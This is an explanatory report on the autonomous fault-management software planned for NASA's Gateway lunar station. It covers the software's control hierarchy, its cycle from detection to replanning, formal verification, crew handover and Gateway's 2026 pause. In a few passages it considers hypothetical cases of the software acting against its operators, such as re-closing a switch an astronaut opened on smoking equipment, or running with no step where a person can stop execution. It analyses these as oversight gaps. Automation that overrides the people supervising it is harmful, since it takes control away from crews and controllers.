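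If a faulty experiment overloaded the circuit, the reset fails. The module manager then switches off the experiment and orders another reset. If the trouble is in power generation, which is in a different module, the problem goes up to the vehicle system manager.

The hierarchy is meant to keep each piece of software simple. The life-support controller's software must include the fact that it depends on something outside itself, but only the level above must identify what that is. The hierarchy also suited a station whose modules came from several countries, because each builder could largely keep its own software as long as that software could report to the level above and accept commands.

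Messages take time to travel up and down this strict hierarchy, which is a drawback when one module needs to react quickly to a fault in another, as may happen during refuelling. Anderson, Fuller and Olansen describe direct data links between modules as a possible solution.

People would have interacted with the hierarchy through its top level, the vehicle system manager. In Badger and colleagues' design, it sends its status to the people aboard or on Earth and accepts commands from ground control. If an astronaut's command followed the same route, a request to turn on a fan would pass through the vehicle system manager, the module manager and the life-support controller. NASA's override requirement would be hard to meet with that route alone, because a failure at any of the three levels could block the command.

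### One fault from detection to a new plan

In *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* (2023), Aaseng, Do and colleagues describe a prototype that they tested on an engine fault. Software could handle a failed fan through the same sequence of steps.

The station is preparing to change its orbit. Its main engine can do this in four minutes, while the smaller backup engines need an hour. Two separate control routes lead to the main engine, each with a power switch and a controller card. Suppose the card on the first route has already failed, and the card on the second fails an hour before ignition. The software then works through six steps:

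1. **Detection.** It compares readings with what they should be and marks each test as pass, fail or unknown.
2. **Diagnosis.** It finds the part that could explain the failed tests.
3. **Attempted recovery.** It treats the fault as temporary and tries a repair up to three times. If the fault remains, it classes the fault as permanent.
4. **Lost functions.** It works out what the station can no longer do.
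5. **Replanning.** It builds a new timeline around the backup engines.
6. **Execution.** It sends out the tasks in the new plan and tracks whether each one finishes.

Diagnosis works by elimination, as it did in NASA's 2012 trials in a mock habitat. The method depends on accurate tests, because a sensor that wrongly reports power would cause a failed power supply to be ruled out.

The fourth step distinguishes a broken part from the effects of its failure. When the first card failed, the station lost only its spare route to the engine, so the plan didn't change, but the second failure left the station without the engine.

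Replanning is harder than swapping one engine for another, because the burn now ends 56 minutes later. The burn and some of the later experiments must take place during "thermal excursions", which can last at most two hours and must be at least ten hours apart. Delaying the first excursion therefore delays the second and the experiments in it.

The planner looks for a timeline that obeys all the fixed rules and satisfies as many preferences as possible. With two preferences, it maximises:

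score = V₁y₁ + V₂y₂

Each *V* is the value people assigned to a preference, and each *y* is 1 if the plan satisfies that preference and 0 if not. Suppose keeping two experiments in order is worth 2, and running one of them while a large antenna on Earth is in view is worth 1. If the new timeline can't satisfy both preferences, the planner keeps the order and drops the antenna preference. In the published example, it also dropped the transmission of that experiment's data.

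The prototype produced a correct plan in all seven scenarios, but Aaseng and colleagues chose faults that each had a single identifiable cause and assumed that no test would return an unknown result. If several causes remain possible, engineers could prepare a response for every combination, but there are soon too many combinations to manage. Four faults can combine in 15 ways (2⁴ − 1), and 159 faults in about 7 × 10⁴⁷.

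One alternative they suggest is to respond to the lost function instead of the cause of the failure. This makes sense for life support, since a crew in still air needs ventilation whichever part of the fan has failed. Defining the right response to each loss would still take a great deal of expert knowledge.

### Where a person could step in

Aaseng and colleagues say little about what a crew member or controller could do during these steps.

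| Step | Role described for people |
|---|---|
| Detection and diagnosis | None |
| Attempted recovery | None during the attempts; the limit of three is set beforehand |
| Lost functions | Operators can use the results to identify the next worst failure and reduce the risk |
| Replanning | Users rank their preferences beforehand; no approval of the new plan |
| Execution | None, including no command to stop |

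Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger write in *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture* that the vehicle system manager included crew interfaces and could operate anywhere from complete autonomy to manual control by the crew. They don't explain which steps a person could approve or stop. The system was a prototype for testing how the parts worked together, so the missing detail doesn't show that Gateway would have lacked such controls.

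The best time for people to approve a plan would be between replanning and execution, when the plan is complete and the software hasn't yet acted on it. In the engine example, this would add little delay, because the backup engines start warming up 90 minutes before every burn in case they are needed, and a message to Earth and back takes under three seconds. If the card failed moments before ignition, there might be no time to ask for approval, and someone would have to decide in advance whether the software should switch engines or cancel the burn.

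Setting preferences beforehand is a weaker form of control. It lets people decide what matters most in situations they foresee, but it doesn't help an astronaut who can see that the diagnosis is wrong.

### Running an empty habitat in Houston

NASA had already tested an earlier version on a simulated habitat at Johnson Space Center. In *Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System*, Aaseng, Frank and colleagues describe a test lasting several days, built around a 55-minute period in shadow when the habitat had to run on batteries. The test used real power equipment and a computer simulation of the life support.

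Every five minutes, a power controller forecast how much energy would be available over the next two hours. The vehicle system manager used the forecast to schedule each of 13 pieces of equipment to be on or off in each five-minute slot. The schedule had to follow rules, such as never leaving a certain system off for more than half an hour. It also ranked the equipment by importance. If a fault reduced the power supply, the power controller could immediately switch off the least important equipment, and the manager then made a new schedule.

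Frank reports that the software monitored 208 readings, could respond to 159 faults and handled plans of 312 steps (13 pieces of equipment times 24 time slots). The software worked as intended in all eight scenarios.

The result is encouraging but covers a short and fairly simple period. Gateway's 21 days would have been about 550 times as long as the time in shadow. In NASA's water-recovery test, some software faults took weeks to appear. The planner also ran on an ordinary desktop computer, while three flight computers shared detection and diagnosis and checked each other's output.

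Since the habitat was empty, the engineers removed the user interface from the diagnostic software, which NASA was also adapting for Orion's crews and controllers. The test therefore provided no evidence about whether a person could follow or overrule the software's decisions.

To create faults, the engineers used a hidden command that opened or closed a power switch without the usual record. The software identified the unexpected change as a fault. It might respond the same way if someone bypassed the hierarchy and operated a device directly, though Badger and colleagues don't discuss that case.

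The software could mistake a switch that an astronaut had opened by hand for a fault. If it then tried to repair the fault, it might close the switch and restore power to equipment that the astronaut had shut down because it was smoking. Adjustable autonomy, as in NASA's earlier ground tests, would avoid this by letting a person take over one device while the software left it alone. Figueroa (2023) defines Gateway as having command authority over its modules "by default", which allows for exceptions but doesn't specify who could make them.

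### What a proof can promise

Engineers can't test every situation that such software might meet, so the Gateway team also used mathematical methods. One was the assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component will do provided that certain conditions hold. An invented contract for life support might be:

if power ≥ 500 watts, then carbon dioxide ≤ 3 mmHg

If engineers can show that the life-support controller keeps this contract and that the power controller always supplies 500 watts, they have also shown that carbon dioxide stays within its limit. They can check each controller separately, which helps when different companies build them.

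Another method, model checking, uses a program to explore every state that a simplified model of the software can reach. It is good at finding deadlocks. For example, a life-support controller might wait for power before reporting that it is ready, while the power controller waits for that report before supplying power. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they keep the fans from ever starting. An ordinary test could easily miss a deadlock that depends on an unusual order of events.

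The number of possible states makes proof difficult. Forty devices that can each be on or off have about 1.1 trillion combinations (2⁴⁰), so engineers have to leave out detail, and the proof covers only the simplified model. Dabney and colleagues acknowledge that they had to develop the vehicle system manager with fairly crude versions of the modules, so unexpected behaviour could still emerge when the real modules were combined near the end of development.

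A proof also can't show that engineers chose the right limits, and software can apply a limit correctly and still raise a false alarm. Dabney and colleagues cite a SpaceX launch in November 2020 when three temperature sensors on propellant heaters gave readings outside their limits. The heaters were fine, but the limit was too conservative.

A contract also guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. If the power drops to 400 watts, the invented contract no longer guarantees anything about the air, at a time when the crew would most want to know its condition. The team therefore planned to check contracts during flight as well. *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023) describes a monitor that compares live data with formulas that can include time limits, such as "if smoke appears, the fans stop within five seconds".

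In Badger and colleagues' framework, a component that receives bad data can stop and show operators where the problem began, or switch to a method that maintains safety but gives up some performance. Stopping is easier for people to understand, but it may be the wrong choice for a component that controls oxygen.

Model checking might also have helped people give commands. *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems* (Badger, 2026) describes plans to use it during operations to predict how the station would respond to commands from the ground. A controller could then learn, before opening a valve, that the software would respond by closing another. Dabney and colleagues considered a complete search during flight impractical, but thought looking a limited number of steps ahead was promising.

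### Handing over to a crew

In the 2023 account of the monitor, the software would run the station by itself when nobody was aboard and there was little monitoring from Earth, and would only advise when a crew was aboard and monitoring was full. The hardest case lies between these extremes, when a crew is aboard but has lost contact with Earth. Four people might have more work than they could do if the software only advised, but full automation could act against them.

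Badger and colleagues propose an "autonomy dial" that affects only the parts of the software that issue commands. Monitoring, diagnosis and planning would continue at every setting, so a crew that took control would still have up-to-date information about the station. Different subsystems could have different settings. Neither Badger and colleagues nor Dabney and colleagues say who would turn the dial, or whether opening the hatch would change the setting automatically.

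The right response to a fault depends on whether anyone is aboard. If the batteries run low on an empty station, switching off the cabin fans is a sensible way to save power. With people aboard, the same action would let carbon dioxide build up around their faces. Treating an empty station as occupied merely wastes power. It would therefore be safer to change the station's priorities before an arriving crew opens the hatch, and to change them back only after a departing crew has closed it.

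An arriving crew would depend on the software even before docking. In one of Badger and colleagues' simulations, the air-analysis instrument loses power as an Orion capsule approaches. A flight rule forbids the capsule to continue past certain points if the habitat's air is unacceptable, so the vehicle system manager pauses the docking. It switches off the experiment that overloaded the circuit, waits for the instrument to recover and lets the docking continue. A crew short of propellant might reasonably dock anyway and deal with the air later, but the simulation didn't include anyone making that choice.

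People can keep some authority over a spacecraft after its crew leaves. NASA expects them to be able to monitor a vacated part of the spacecraft from mission control or from wherever the crew has gone. But nobody could reach a hand-operated valve left in the wrong position, and robots able to work inside Gateway were only a possible later addition.

Losing contact with Earth would be another handover, this time without warning. *Implementation of Data-Driven Fault Recovery Actions for Gateway Vehicle Systems Manager* (Ohi, Aaseng and colleagues, 2026) describes a response to such a loss that the planner assembles from simpler actions. Engineers could define this response in data files instead of rewriting the flight software, which the schedule left little time to do. Data files make a response easier to change, but a mistake in one could be as dangerous as a mistake in the code.

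### Gateway's status in 2026

NASA announced in March 2026 that it would pause Gateway "in its current form" and focus on a base on the Moon's surface, according to Forecast International's *NASA Scraps Lunar Gateway . . . for Now*. Novaspace's *The End of Gateway* calls this a cancellation and dates it to 24 March.

In April NASA ordered Northrop Grumman to stop work on HALO, the station's first living module. HALO was to carry two of the three computers for the vehicle system manager. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) reports that the module had widespread corrosion. NASA's inspector general estimated that HALO would not have been ready until July 2031, and the station not until 2032 at the earliest.

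The hardware is now going to other projects. In August NASA said that HALO technology would go into three demonstration missions for the Moon base. The European Space Agency planned to continue its own Gateway work, according to Lenta.ru's *Европа продолжит создание отменной США окололунной станции Gateway* (2026).

NASA doesn't appear to have announced what will happen to the vehicle system manager. Northrop Grumman lists autonomy among the technologies that the three missions will develop, but this could mean HALO's own software rather than the vehicle system manager above it. Engineers were still testing Gateway's flight software when NASA changed course. *Simulink-Flight Software Bridge for Model Based Testing* (Matta and Carbone, 2026), a set of slides dated 11 March, reports tests of the software's battery control and lists life support as future work. It also proposes using the test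 tools in other NASA programs.

Parts of the vehicle system manager should be reusable, because the team built it on Core Flight System, software that NASA shares between missions. A Moon base that stood empty between crews would need similar software. NASA is reassigning the station's staff to work on the Moon base where it can, according to Moon Monday's *Ignition, not yet liftoff, of NASA’s ambitious Artemis Moonbase plan*, so the people who designed Gateway's software may build its successor.
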